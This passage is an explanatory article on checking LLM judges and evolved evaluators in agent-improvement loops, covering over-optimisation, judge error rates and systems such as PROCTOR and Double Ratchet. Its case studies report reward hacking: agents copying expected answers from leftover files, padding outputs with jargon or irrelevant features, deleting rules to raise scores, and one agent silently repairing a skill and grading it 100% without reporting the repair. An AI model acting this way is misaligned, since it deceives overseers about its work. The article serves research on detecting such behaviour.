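# Checking the automated evaluators of AI agents with an independent, stronger judge

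## What is an independent judge audit?

An independent judge audit checks the automatic scoring of an AI system. Developers now improve many AI agents (language models that carry out tasks in several steps, often with tools such as a search engine) with a program that tries changes and keeps the ones that raise a score. The score often comes from a second language model. In an audit, the developer gives outputs from before and after the changes to another model that had no part in the scoring, and checks whether it also rates the later outputs higher.

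Such checks matter most where no answer key exists. A program can test code or compare a sum with the known result, but it cannot grade a research summary or medical advice this way. People are too slow and expensive to grade thousands of drafts. A language model is cheap enough to grade all of them, but it makes mistakes, and an automatic search for higher scores can end up exploiting them.

### An improvement loop

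*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a loop that revises an agent's instructions. The agent, a small open model called Llama 3.1 8B, writes peer reviews of ten scientific papers, starting with one vague line of instructions. A second model, Gemini-3-Flash, grades each review against ten yes-or-no criteria on the quality of the result, its style and its efficiency, with a penalty for misrepresenting facts. The loop turns the failed criteria into written feedback, and Gemini, in a separate call, uses it to rewrite the agent's instructions. The agent then writes new reviews, which Gemini grades. After one revision, the score rose from 0.47 to 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Instructions prepared by an expert scored 0.82.

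Most loops repeat many times and need a rule for what to keep. The optimiser in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs the agent on a small batch of tasks, then shows a language model the current instructions, a record of what the agent did, the score and any written feedback, and asks for better instructions. If the new version scores higher on the same batch, the optimiser adds it to a pool of candidates and tests it on a larger set of validation tasks. When the budget runs out, the optimiser returns the candidate with the best average score on the validation tasks. This process changes only the text of the instructions, while other loops change the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

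The evaluation signal is the score or verdict that a loop tries to raise. It is called the reward when a model trains on it, and the model or agent being revised is called the policy. A loop that keeps whatever scores higher cannot distinguish a policy that does the task better from one whose output merely suits the evaluator. Reward hacking means raising the evaluation signal without doing the intended task better. For example, if one criterion asks for a "well-organized" answer, a model can open every answer with a tidy bulleted summary and get the credit regardless of the content (Yang, Guo and colleagues, *Rubric Dropout*, 2026). Hacking a set of tests tends to mean gaming an explicit rule. When the evaluator is a language model reading prose, the tricks are flattery, self-praise and length, according to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement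 Learning* (2026).

Changing the grader already gives some idea of how much a gain depends on the evaluator. Rao and Callison-Burch repeated their comparison with GPT-5.4-mini as the grader and freshly written reviews. The revised instructions still beat the vague line, 0.74 to 0.58, but the gain fell from 0.38 to 0.16, and the expert's instructions were ahead again at 0.78. Some of the drop may come from the new reviews rather than the new grader, and the comparison used only ten papers, so nobody can tell from these figures how much of the original gain was real.

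### Origins

The measurement behind these audits is older than the practice of using chat models as graders. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on this "gold" model's labels for pairs of outputs. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for the results.

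The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For the simplest kind of optimisation, in which the policy writes *n* answers and the proxy picks the best, they fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the optimised policy has moved from the original one, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at d = α/2β. Beyond that point, more optimisation makes the output worse by the gold standard. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) takes this as the definition of over-optimisation: a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. The experiment was clean because the gold model was correct by construction. No auditing judge outside the laboratory has that standing.

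A year later, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, argued for using LLM judges, which are language models that grade an output or pick the better of two. They compared GPT-4's verdicts with human votes on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other. This result is for chat answers from 2023, so it does not by itself show that LLM judges agree with humans as often on the long outputs of today's agents.

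Since then, programs have begun to search for and revise the evaluators themselves. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolves a metric alongside the agent it scores. In *Verify by Doing* (2026), a reviewing model chooses between rival evaluation procedures. An evolved evaluator is one that an automated search has written or revised.

### How a language model grades

A judge can score one output at a time or compare two outputs for the same task. Scoring requires only one reading of each output, but Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores may miss small differences and are likely to shift when the judge model changes. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, but an audit of one agent before and after improvement has only two versions to compare.

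Judges often favour whichever answer they read first. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped, as *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) does for documents, slides and videos that agents produce. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won in both orders, and otherwise a tie. Decided pairs are those left after removing ties and verdicts that change with the order. Reports often give win rates over decided pairs alone, so the reader also needs to know how many there were. Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, 30 are tied or flip with the order, and the new version wins 49 of the other 70. Its win rate is 70% of decided pairs and 49% of all pairs.

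Single scores usually rest on a rubric, a written list of criteria. In the version that Yang and colleagues use for training, the judge marks each criterion *k* as met (s = 1) or not met (s = 0), each criterion has a weight w, and the score is the weighted share of criteria met:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ.

If three criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1, an output that meets the first and last scores 4/6, or 0.67. The rubric makes the grading explicit, and strengths or faults it doesn't list have no effect on the score.

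Most of these judgements are reference-free, meaning the judge has no correct answer to compare with. The effect is clearest in mathematics. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to grade answers to ten problems, showing the answers in both orders, and it passed a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. When GPT-4 was also given a reference solution, it failed in 3. It could solve some of the problems it misgraded, but the answers it was grading had misled it. Twenty gradings by a 2023 model are weak evidence of error rates today, but the risk of being misled this way is a general reason for caution when a judge has only the agent's own account.

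### Counting a judge's errors

A judge can err by rejecting correct outputs or accepting wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these errors. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that the judge accepts. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The judge's discrimination is TPR minus FPR, also called the Youden index, J. The counts below are invented.

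| | Judge A accepts | Judge B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Of 100 correct outputs | 90 (TPR 0.90) | 70 (TPR 0.70) |
| Of 100 wrong outputs | 30 (FPR 0.30) | 10 (FPR 0.10) |
| Discrimination (TPR − FPR) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both judges are right 160 times out of 200. A judge that accepted everything would have a TPR and an FPR of 1 and no discrimination.

Judge A is the riskier of the two inside an improvement loop. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty evaluators, reports that in code generation experiments, false positives did more harm than false negatives at the same level of discrimination. It also stresses that the pattern of errors matters more than their number. Random mistakes mostly slow learning, but if the judge accepts wrong outputs because of a recognisable feature, such as an opening phrase, the policy can learn to keep producing them.

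The same quantities show how a score can rise on its own. If a share p of the outputs is correct, the judge accepts a share

q = FPR + J × p.

When half the outputs are correct, judge A accepts 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 60% of them. If the agent improves until 60% are correct and the judge's error rates stay the same, the accepted share rises to 66%, a gain of six points when the true gain is ten. If instead half the outputs are still correct but the agent learns to write wrong answers more persuasively, the judge's FPR might rise from 0.30 to 0.40. The accepted share would then be 0.40 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 65%, even though the agent is no better. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these cases in comparisons of old and new agent versions. Constant error rates shrink a real difference (as long as J is positive), while error rates that vary with the version can create a difference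 where none exists or reverse a real one.

Measuring a judge's error rates requires an anchor, a small set of items with trusted labels. For example, *Better with Experience* (2026) used a pairwise judge, built on GPT-4.1, to compare explanatory notes on health claims. The judge agreed with the majority of human annotators on 91 of 100 pairs, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Li also points out that re-grading a frozen set of old outputs can show that the judge has changed, but not that it errs more often on the new agent's outputs. Anchors can also be used to test calibration, which is how closely a judge's scores or stated confidence match how often it is right.

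### Three properties of an audit

An auditing judge is separate from the evaluator and expected to be more reliable, and its verdicts are not used in the optimisation. Yang and colleagues used such a judge when they trained models on medical and scientific questions. Their training judge, gpt-4o-mini, supplied the reward. Every 20 training steps, claude-sonnet-4-6, a stronger model from another company, graded the policy's answers to a separate set of questions. They did not train on the stronger judge's verdicts because it cost about 20 times as much. Both judges' scores rose at first, but then the stronger judge's scores fell while the training judge's kept rising.

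If the judge isn't separate from the evaluator, the audit repeats the evaluator's mistakes. The same model with the same prompt and rubric will tend to overrate the same bulleted summary, so its agreement with the evaluator shows only that the model is consistent.

If there is no reason to expect the second judge to be more reliable, a disagreement doesn't show which judge is right. In the peer-review loop, for example, nothing shows that GPT-5.4-mini, the second grader, grades reviews better than Gemini-3-Flash, so 0.74 is a second opinion on the revised instructions and not a correction of 0.85. Even a judge expected to be more reliable can be wrong. Yang and colleagues don't interpret the size of the gap between their two judges. They rely on the curves moving apart, because a fixed bias in either judge could shift its curve but not bend it downwards.

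Once the auditing judge's verdicts are used to optimise an agent, the judge becomes another target for optimisation. This can happen even if no agent is trained on the verdicts. Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation even when they simply selected the highest-scoring of many answers. By the same logic, a developer who audits fifty candidate agents and ships the highest-scoring one is already optimising against the audit, and needs a fresh check to learn how good that agent is. Stopping a training run when the audit score starts to fall is a milder case of the same problem.

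### Stronger and independent judges

A judge can be stronger without being independent, and vice versa. It may be stronger because the model is more capable, because it has better information, or because it has more time and tools, for instance to run code or open the sources that a report cites. Zheng and colleagues made GPT-4 a stronger judge of mathematics without replacing it. Asking it to reason step by step reduced its failures from 14 to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced them to 3. Because the model was the same throughout, any blind spot that neither the reasoning nor the solution addressed would have remained.

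A judge is independent to the extent that its errors have different sources from those of the evaluator it checks. Using a different model helps, especially one from another developer, because judges can show self-preference, favouring outputs from their own model or model family more than the quality warrants. *Insights Generator* (2026) tests for this by having GPT-5.4 grade the same reports again. But the rubric and prompts stayed the same, so a fault in either would have affected both rounds of grading. Using a stronger judge also does not make up for an incomplete rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges that worked without it preferred the model from before training.

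Judge models with different names can also make the same errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges had only about two effective votes, meaning that their errors overlapped so much that the panel provided roughly as much information as two judges who err independently. To find out whether two judges from different companies accept the same wrong answers, a developer has to test them on outputs whose quality is known.

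## What goes wrong when an agent improves against an unchecked evaluator?

An improvement loop can promote a broken agent even when every part of the loop works as designed. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes such a case from several months of running these loops on legal documents and code. The agent being revised was itself an LLM judge that rated codebases from 1 to 5 on qualities such as readability and robustness. The evaluation signal was the judge's mean absolute error, the average distance between its ratings and reference ratings for the same codebases. A second model, the optimiser, rewrote the judge's instructions, and the loop kept whichever version had the lowest error.

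In one round, the optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a few placeholder words in brackets. With nothing to grade against, the judge replied in prose without the expected ratings. The code that collects the ratings raised an error, but other code caught it and entered a 3 for every quality. A constant 3 happened to be closer to the human ratings than the working judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop promoted the broken instructions as the best candidate, and only a human review caught the mistake.

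In an invented example, the reference ratings of four codebases are 2, 3, 3 and 4, and a working judge rates them 4, 3, 5 and 5. The judge's average error is 1.25. Rating every codebase 3 gives an average error of 0.5, although those ratings contain no information about any of the codebases.

An auditing judge would have needed the raw replies to see that they contained no ratings, because the collected ratings were a row of plausible 3s. A program that stops when it can't find a rating would have prevented the problem without a second judge.

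### Four classes of failure

Wahi lists eleven failures and groups them by where the evaluation breaks: in the judge, in the metric and the surrounding test program, in the labels, or in how the optimiser exploits the score. An auditing judge that compares outputs could catch only some of these.

Judge bias is the most obvious problem to check for with a second judge. In one codebase, a service reserved memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which crashes a program under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. Another codebase contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 and described the error handling as defensive, so its comments covered the relevant code but assessed it wrongly. A judge can also get priorities wrong. When an agent reviewing a contract flagged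 an illegal 36-month term with automatic renewal, the judge failed the agent for not flagging a stray semicolon in the same clause.

Another judge could catch these mistakes only if it did not share the preference for tidy code. All the models in Wahi's loops came from one family, so his results give no evidence on whether a judge from another developer would have done better. Running the service under load is a more reliable test for the memory fault than asking any model to read the code.

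Faults in the metric or the test program often penalise good work. In Wahi's compliance tests, the agent quotes the passage that breaks a rule, and the metric compares it with the passage a human reviewer marked. The score is the number of words the two passages share divided by the number of words in both, counting shared words once. The agent passes at 0.50 or above. If the reviewer marked 40 words and the agent quotes only the 18 that matter, it scores 0.45 and fails. In another case, a revised agent returned correct findings as a list, but the scoring program was written for a different data format and crashed. The crash could halt the run, or give the revision a score of 0% and cause the loop to discard it.

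A judge comparing outputs could recognise both as good work only if someone showed it the rejected versions. An audit that compares the starting agent with the final one never includes those versions.

Wrong labels can lead an optimiser to make an agent worse. A program that imported human reviewers' decisions labelled a clause compliant whenever the record lacked a particular phrase, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. The agent correctly flagged that one agreement lacked mandatory tax clauses, but the judge followed the faulty label and counted the finding as a false alarm. The optimiser responded by deleting the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job.

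An auditing judge with access to the same labels would have approved the change. Without the labels, it might have detected that the new version no longer checked for tax clauses, but only if it had information that those clauses were mandatory. Tracing a sample of labels back to the reviewers' comments would be a more direct way to find the fault.

The simplest reward hacking occurred in some early runs, where the agents could open files left over from previous tests. They found the expected answer to the current case and copied it. On a suite of 47 contract cases, these runs scored 100%. With the old files deleted and file access removed, the same agent scored 68.1%, or 32 of 47. Wahi found the pattern in six suites. Every run that exploited the files scored 100%, while scores without file access ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%.

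A judge comparing outputs would probably have preferred the cheating runs, because the copied answers were the expected ones. An auditor would have needed the record of the agent's actions, which contained the evidence of cheating.

The optimiser also found a trick that was easier to see in the text. One judge gave credit for certain technical terms, so the optimiser told the agent to begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. An independent judge has a good chance of catching this, because the two versions identify the defects equally well and differ mainly in wording, but only if it gives less credit for the same terms.

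A perfect score can hide a fault even when the agent isn't trying to cheat. *AEVAL* (2026) describes tests of skills, which are reusable instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. One skill failed on its first run because a configuration entry was missing. The agent running the test repaired the skill without reporting it, ran the skill again and gave it a 100% pass grade, using conditions the agent had written after seeing the corrected output. The final output was sound, so a judge reading it would have had no reason to object. Comparing the skill's files before and after the test would have revealed the repair.

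### PROCTOR

Wahi first tried to correct his code-quality judge by rewriting its rubric, with little success. The system he now uses, PROCTOR, keeps LLM judges but lets mechanical checks overrule them. It divides the work among four roles:

- The Orchestrator runs the tests, keeps the records and applies changes. It is the only role with access to files and tools.
- The Critic reads failed training cases and diagnoses the cause, but may not propose new instructions.
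- The Optimizer turns the diagnosis into a small change, or patch, which it cannot test or apply.
- The Teacher grades the text of the patch, for instance on whether a new rule would work on unseen cases or only repeats a training case.

The agent under test works in a sandbox, a closed workspace that contains no earlier results. Before a patch reaches the Teacher, mechanical checks reject it if it adds more than one example or any instruction to read files or run commands. They also limit the number of edits and confirm that the instructions still parse and specify the same output format.

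Let S be the current instructions, p a patch, and S ⊕ p the instructions with the patch added. M(p) is 1 if the patch passes every mechanical check, T(p) is 1 if the Teacher approves it, and R is the share of training cases that the agent passes. The Orchestrator applies the patch only if

M(p) ∧ T(p) = 1,

and keeps it only if

R(S ⊕ p) ≥ R(S).

The patch needs both approvals, so if M(p) is 0, it fails even if the Teacher approves it. It also must not lower the pass rate when the agent repeats the tests. A patch that fails at any stage goes back to the Optimizer, and after three failed attempts the Orchestrator restores the last working version.

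This rule's weak point is R. In the free-form contract suites, an LLM judge decides whether the agent passes each case, so R includes that judge's errors. The stock passage of technical terms raised the measured pass rate, so it would easily have met the second condition. Deleting the tax rules would have met it too, because the labels were wrong. In both cases, only the mechanical checks or the Teacher could have stopped the patch.

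For suites of at least 20 cases, PROCTOR's Orchestrator also sets aside a fixed group of test cases at the start. The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher never see these cases, and the Orchestrator sees only the overall pass rate on them. If the pass rate rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones, the Orchestrator records a warning. On the largest suite, optimisation raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this his only defensible evidence that a gain carried over to new cases. The evidence is weak, because 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two cases, and repeating an unchanged test typically moved his results by up to one case.

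Canary cases are test cases that no honest agent can pass. The idea came from a faulty case in the 47-case contract suite that required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. The agents that copied answers passed it, which exposed them. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose, so an honest agent can score at most 46 out of 47 on a suite of that size, and a perfect score triggers an investigation. A canary can reveal that answers have leaked even if nobody knows how. It fails if an agent copies only some of the answers and misses the canary, by chance or deliberately.

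Over about fifty iterations on ten suites, Wahi counted 13 rejections or reversals. In six, a patch passed the mechanical checks and the Teacher's review but lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three other patches told the agent to use tools, and two more added too many examples. The last two events were the placeholder rubric and the copied answers, so the total includes a prompt that, by Wahi's account, the loop promoted and only a person caught.

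Wahi acknowledges PROCTOR's limits. The Teacher is an LLM judge with the usual biases, and it reads text written to win its approval. After a rejection, the Optimizer receives the Teacher's objections and tries again, so a patch accepted on the third attempt may fit the Teacher's preferences better without being a better patch. This feedback also means that the Teacher is not an auditing judge in the sense used here. The mechanical checks catch only problems listed in advance, and most of the held-out groups are too small to reveal anything but large failures.

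The evidence comes from one author's field report on internal systems that nobody else can run. The suites have 9 to 100 cases, and each pass rate comes from a single run. People supplied the reference ratings for only 15 of the 54 codebases, and a model calibrated on those ratings supplied the rest. Wahi recorded the failures he came across while doing other work, so the catalogue shows that these failures can happen but not how often. He leaves the question of how well PROCTOR improves agents to a companion paper.

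### False passes and false failures

The direction of a judge's errors matters especially for agents that write their own skills and have to discard the bad ones. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Ratchet*, built such an agent. It writes skills from groups of similar failures and gives each skill a score,

c = (successes − failures) / trials.

It retires any skill that has a score of −0.10 or below after at least 100 trials. On a set of difficult programming tasks, the agent's pass rate rose from about 26% to 58% over 100 rounds. The team also proved a limit on how far bad skills can reduce the agent's expected performance below its level with no skills, but the proof assumes that c is an unbiased estimate of a skill's contribution. Test suites in programming come closer to meeting this assumption than reference-free judging of reports does.

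*The Blind Curator* (2026), by the same team, tests what happens when the judge is biased. The team started with a reward computed by fixed rules, so they knew the right verdicts, then deliberately corrupted some of them. The agent wrote reports, and the team cross-checked the results on code generation. When the errors went equally in both directions, the agent still retired its bad skills. When failures were passed as successes, the agent stopped retiring bad skills once the rate of these errors crossed a sharp threshold, and collecting more data did not fix the problem.

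Ratchet's rule illustrates the difference. Suppose a skill succeeds in 30 of 100 trials. Its score is −0.40, so the agent should retire it. If the judge wrongly passes 30% of the failures, it reports 30 + 21 = 51 successes, the score becomes +0.02 and the agent keeps the skill. If the judge also wrongly fails 30% of the successes, it reports 21 + 21 = 42 successes, the score is −0.16 and the agent retires the skill. The second judge makes more mistakes, but they partly cancel out. Running more trials with the first judge would only make the estimate of the wrong score more precise.

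The damage may not appear in the agent's overall results. *The Blind Curator* reports that quality fell only where the false passes also left the agent with too few recorded failures from which to write new skills. Elsewhere, quality held steady even though skill retirement had stopped, so an auditing judge that compared only the agent's final outputs could miss the problem. Turnover alone does not show that retirement works, because a full library may still drop skills to make room for new ones. The paper recommends injecting known defects before deployment to find out whether a judge's false-pass rate is above the threshold.

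Measured error rates for judges of skills vary widely. In *EvoSpatial* (2026), a system that builds skills and tools for spatial reasoning, the judge accepted 8% of unsupported applications and agreed with people in 85.3% of cases. Judges did much worse in *SkillTV-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for grading agents that use skills. One agent judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.568, or a discrimination of only about 0.14. After its developers revised its instructions using its false passes and false failures on other cases, its balanced accuracy rose to 0.634, or a discrimination of about 0.27.

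False failures can also do harm. When Zhang, Cui and colleagues made Ratchet retire skills after only 20 trials and at any score of zero or below, the gain from having skills disappeared. Under some other retirement rules, a strict grader can itself cause good skills to be retired. *Beyond Gain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined a rule that retires a skill if it changes an agent's pass rate by less than 0.10. If the agent fails every time, with and without the skill, the difference is zero and the skill is retired. On the benchmark SkillsBench, a pass required full marks on every criterion, so a skill that turned a poor attempt into a nearly perfect one would have earned no credit. Of the rule's 31 retirements there, 28 were based on tasks that no run had passed.

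### Which errors do models exploit?

The effect of an evaluator's errors on training is hard to measure because the true quality of each output is usually unknown. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, chose a task where a program can calculate it. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain why software access rules allowed or blocked a request. The model had to cite the features responsible for each decision, such as the user's role or the tool involved. With ten features, there were only 124,416 possible requests, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered to each decision.

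The exact reward combined precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of a sufficient set of reasons that the explanation included:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It also deducted points for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. If three features determine a decision, an explanation that cites only those three features gets a score of 1. An explanation that also cites five irrelevant features has a recall of 1 but a precision of 3/8, and gets a score of 0.55.

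The experimenters replaced this reward with seven faulty verifiers, evaluators that each got one thing wrong. Before training, they measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They trained the policy against each verifier for 150 steps and recorded the exact reward throughout. The policy started with a true score of 0.731. Two values in the last column are from two runs.

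| Verifier | What it gets wrong | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reward | Nothing | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Ignores the reasons and checks the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant additions if the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Ignores precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Noise (15%) | Randomly misreads which features the explanation cites | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
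| Coarse categories | Cannot distinguish some related features | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.023–0.042 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| LLM judge | Uses a model to identify the cited features | 0.090 | 0.865 |

The policy exploited the sufficiency and recall-only verifiers by padding its explanations with irrelevant features. In one sufficiency run, the verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. With the outcome-only verifier, almost every answer gave the correct decision and received the same reward, so the policy had nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps. Random noise wasted part of the training signal. The verifiers with outdated rules or coarse categories mostly did little harm, because they still usually ranked the better explanation higher.

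The LLM judge, a Claude Haiku model, also did no measurable harm. But this was a single run, and the judge only had to recognise which features an explanation cited, which is much easier than deciding whether a contract review is sound.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the damage, meaning the true score lost compared with training on the exact reward, with

damage ≈ β × s × u,

where s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps in which the answers received different rewards. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrate them. For the same amount of misranking, overrating therefore did about 2.3 times as much damage, with a plausible range from 1.7 to 7.3. The likely reason is that a generous verifier rewards a bad habit the policy can learn, while a harsh one mostly wastes good examples. Their advice is to check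 a verifier's rankings before training and, if some bias is unavoidable, to prefer a harsh verifier.

The sufficiency verifier also did some damage in all ten further runs, which repeated the experiment with other software, models and settings. The damage exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but it was smaller than before, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with about 0.22 in the original runs. Five attempts to explain the difference failed. In one of the models, a stronger starting point turned a negligible effect into a clear one, which suggests that a model has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the fault.

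Not all the evidence shows that false passes do more harm than false failures. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues in which false failures did more harm on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The errors in that experiment were random, however, whereas the sufficiency verifier gave padding a high score every time.

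## How are evolved evaluators checked, and what does an outside judge add?

The faulty verifiers in Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment stayed the same throughout training, so the team could measure the verifiers' errors in advance. An evolved evaluator changes while the agent improves, so the results of testing it in the first round may no longer hold by the tenth. A loop that controls both the agent and the evaluator can also raise the score by making the evaluator more lenient.

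To prevent this, part of the checking process has to stay outside the loop's control. *Who Grades the Grader?* (Zhang and colleagues) presents Double Ratchet, a system that uses a small anchor of trusted items. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses larger sets of human decisions and restricts when the evaluator may change. *Verify by Doing* uses no labels and relies on a reviewing model whose instructions never change.

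| | Double Ratchet | Red Queen Gödel Machine | Verify by Doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| What evolves | A metric and the agent's skills | The agents, their evaluators and the agent that edits both | The instructions, skills and rubrics of an agent and its evaluator |
| What stays fixed | Ten trusted items and a held-out anchor | The anchors, the scoring program and, within each stage of the search, the evaluator | The task requirements, the model's weights and the reviewer's instructions |
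| What decides on a new evaluator | Agreement with the ten items and with a consensus on unlabelled outputs | Its score on the anchor, sometimes with a bonus for rejecting outputs that the old evaluator accepted | The reviewer, which must prefer the new evaluator in both orders |
| Outside check | The held-out anchor and separate judges | Software tests, human labels and panels of LLM judges | Benchmark scores computed after the run |

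### Double Ratchet

Double Ratchet is meant for tasks that start without a reliable metric. One loop creates, revises and retires the agent's skills, much as Ratchet does, and a second loop evolves the metric that scores them. The metric combines small detectors that look for faults in an output. For a research report, one detector might look for claims without a source and another for repeated paragraphs (an invented example). A person can read and correct the finished list of detectors more easily than the judgement of a large model.

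The search favours combinations that agree with the labels of ten trusted items and with a consensus on unlabelled outputs. Zhang and colleagues then check the result on a held-out anchor not used in the search, because a search can match ten labels by luck. If each label is pass or fail, a metric that scores at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten. A search that tries 1,000 such metrics has about a 62% chance of finding at least one perfect match.

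When Zhang and colleagues removed the guards that tie the metric to the anchor, the metric collapsed into a vacuous detector. Removing the rules for adding and retiring detectors did not have this effect. A likely explanation is that detectors can easily agree without telling good outputs from bad. For example, two detectors that never find a fault agree on every output, but testing them on a few outputs known to be bad is enough to show that they miss faults.

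There was no existing metric to beat, so the team compared the evolved metric with the best signal the same skill loop could have used. That was the ground truth or, failing that, the best available rubric. If B is the agent's held-out score before improvement, T its score after the loop has used the trusted signal, and M its score after the loop has used the evolved metric, then

retained lift = (M − B) / (T − B).

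An agent that starts at 40% and reaches 60% with the trusted signal but 58% with the evolved metric has retained 90% of the lift. Double Ratchet retained 88–110% on code generation, writing database queries for business data, and writing reports without a reference answer. A value above 100% can arise by chance, so it does not mean that the evolved metric is more accurate than the trusted signal. In report writing, the trusted signal is itself only a rubric. If both agents learn to exploit that rubric, the ratio can be close to 100% even though neither agent writes better reports.

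The skills evolved to exploit the report rubric, and an independent judge detected this. Zhang and colleagues repaired the metric by adding one detector. A judge that took the task into account then preferred the evolved agent's reports to those from before any evolution in 77% of the pairs it decided.

This episode illustrates how an outside judge can supplement a held-out anchor. Because the judge reads new outputs, it has a chance of detecting a trick that the agent learns later, which a fixed set of labelled items may miss. The original agent was also a sound baseline for the final comparison. The repaired agent might have beaten the gaming version simply by dropping the trick, but beating the original agent suggests that the whole process was worthwhile.

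The 77% is still one judge's preference on one task. It could come from 10 of 13 decided pairs or 154 of 200, and only the larger sample would be strong evidence. It is also a share of pairs, so it doesn't measure how much better the reports were or whether their claims were true.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

The Red Queen Gödel Machine searches for better agents by editing their code. Each candidate is a workspace that contains task agents (such as a paper writer), evaluators (such as a paper reviewer), and a meta-agent that can edit all of their code, including its own. The meta-agent cannot edit the program that runs the search and records the scores.

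The search proceeds in stages called epochs. During an epoch, one frozen reviewer grades every writer's papers, so the scores are comparable. The meta-agent's edits also produce new reviewers, which the search tests on an anchor, a set of human-written papers with known accept or reject decisions. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it scores higher on the anchor than the frozen one.

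The score makes allowance for small samples. If a reviewer has judged S papers correctly and F wrongly, its score is the 5th percentile of the distribution

Beta(1 + S, 1 + F).

This score is a cautious estimate of a reviewer's accuracy. A reviewer that is right on 5 of 5 papers scores 0.61, while one that is right on 45 of 50 scores 0.80, so a reviewer can't win just by being lucky on its first few papers.

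Iacob and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm that a mistaken replacement can do. Let Q be an evaluator's true score on the full anchor. If every estimate is within η of the true score and the search picks the highest estimate, then

Q(new) ≥ Q(old) − 2η.

With η = 0.05, the new reviewer could be at most ten percentage points worse than the old one. The guarantee covers only items like those in the anchor, so a reviewer could improve on human-written papers while becoming easier for the writer to fool.

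### Erasing the old evaluator's scores

Replacing an evaluator makes the old scores misleading. Suppose a lenient reviewer accepted 18 of writer A's 20 papers, and a stricter reviewer then accepts 10 of 20 papers from a new writer, B. If the search keeps both records, it will rank A higher, even though the stricter reviewer might have accepted only 4 of A's papers. Scaling down all the old scores would not solve the problem, because it would preserve the old reviewer's ranking of the earlier writers, and the new reviewer may rank them differently.

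The search therefore tags each score with the evaluators that influenced it. When it replaces a reviewer, it deletes the scores that depended on that reviewer and keeps the rest, including software test results. It also keeps the papers, so if it later returns to an old writer, the new reviewer can grade that writer's stored papers instead of new ones. Replacements can occur only at intervals that double in length, so even re-grading every old output each time would take at most 2B gradings for a budget of B evaluations.

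Iacob and colleagues ran the search without erasure. When an evaluator was replaced, the new ranking of candidates correlated at 0.90 or higher with the old one, so the new evaluator had little influence. With erasure, the correlation settled well below 1. In another test without erasure, on paper writing, replacements stopped as outdated scores accumulated. But that run's best reviewer was right on 92.9% of the anchor papers it judged, compared with 95.0% for the full method. The margins of error were about ten points, so this test does not show that erasure led to a more accurate reviewer.

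Keeping one reviewer throughout had a clearer drawback. By the end of that run, the reviewer accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, so its score could no longer guide the search. Its accuracy on the anchor was only 78.2%.

### Correcting a lenient reviewer

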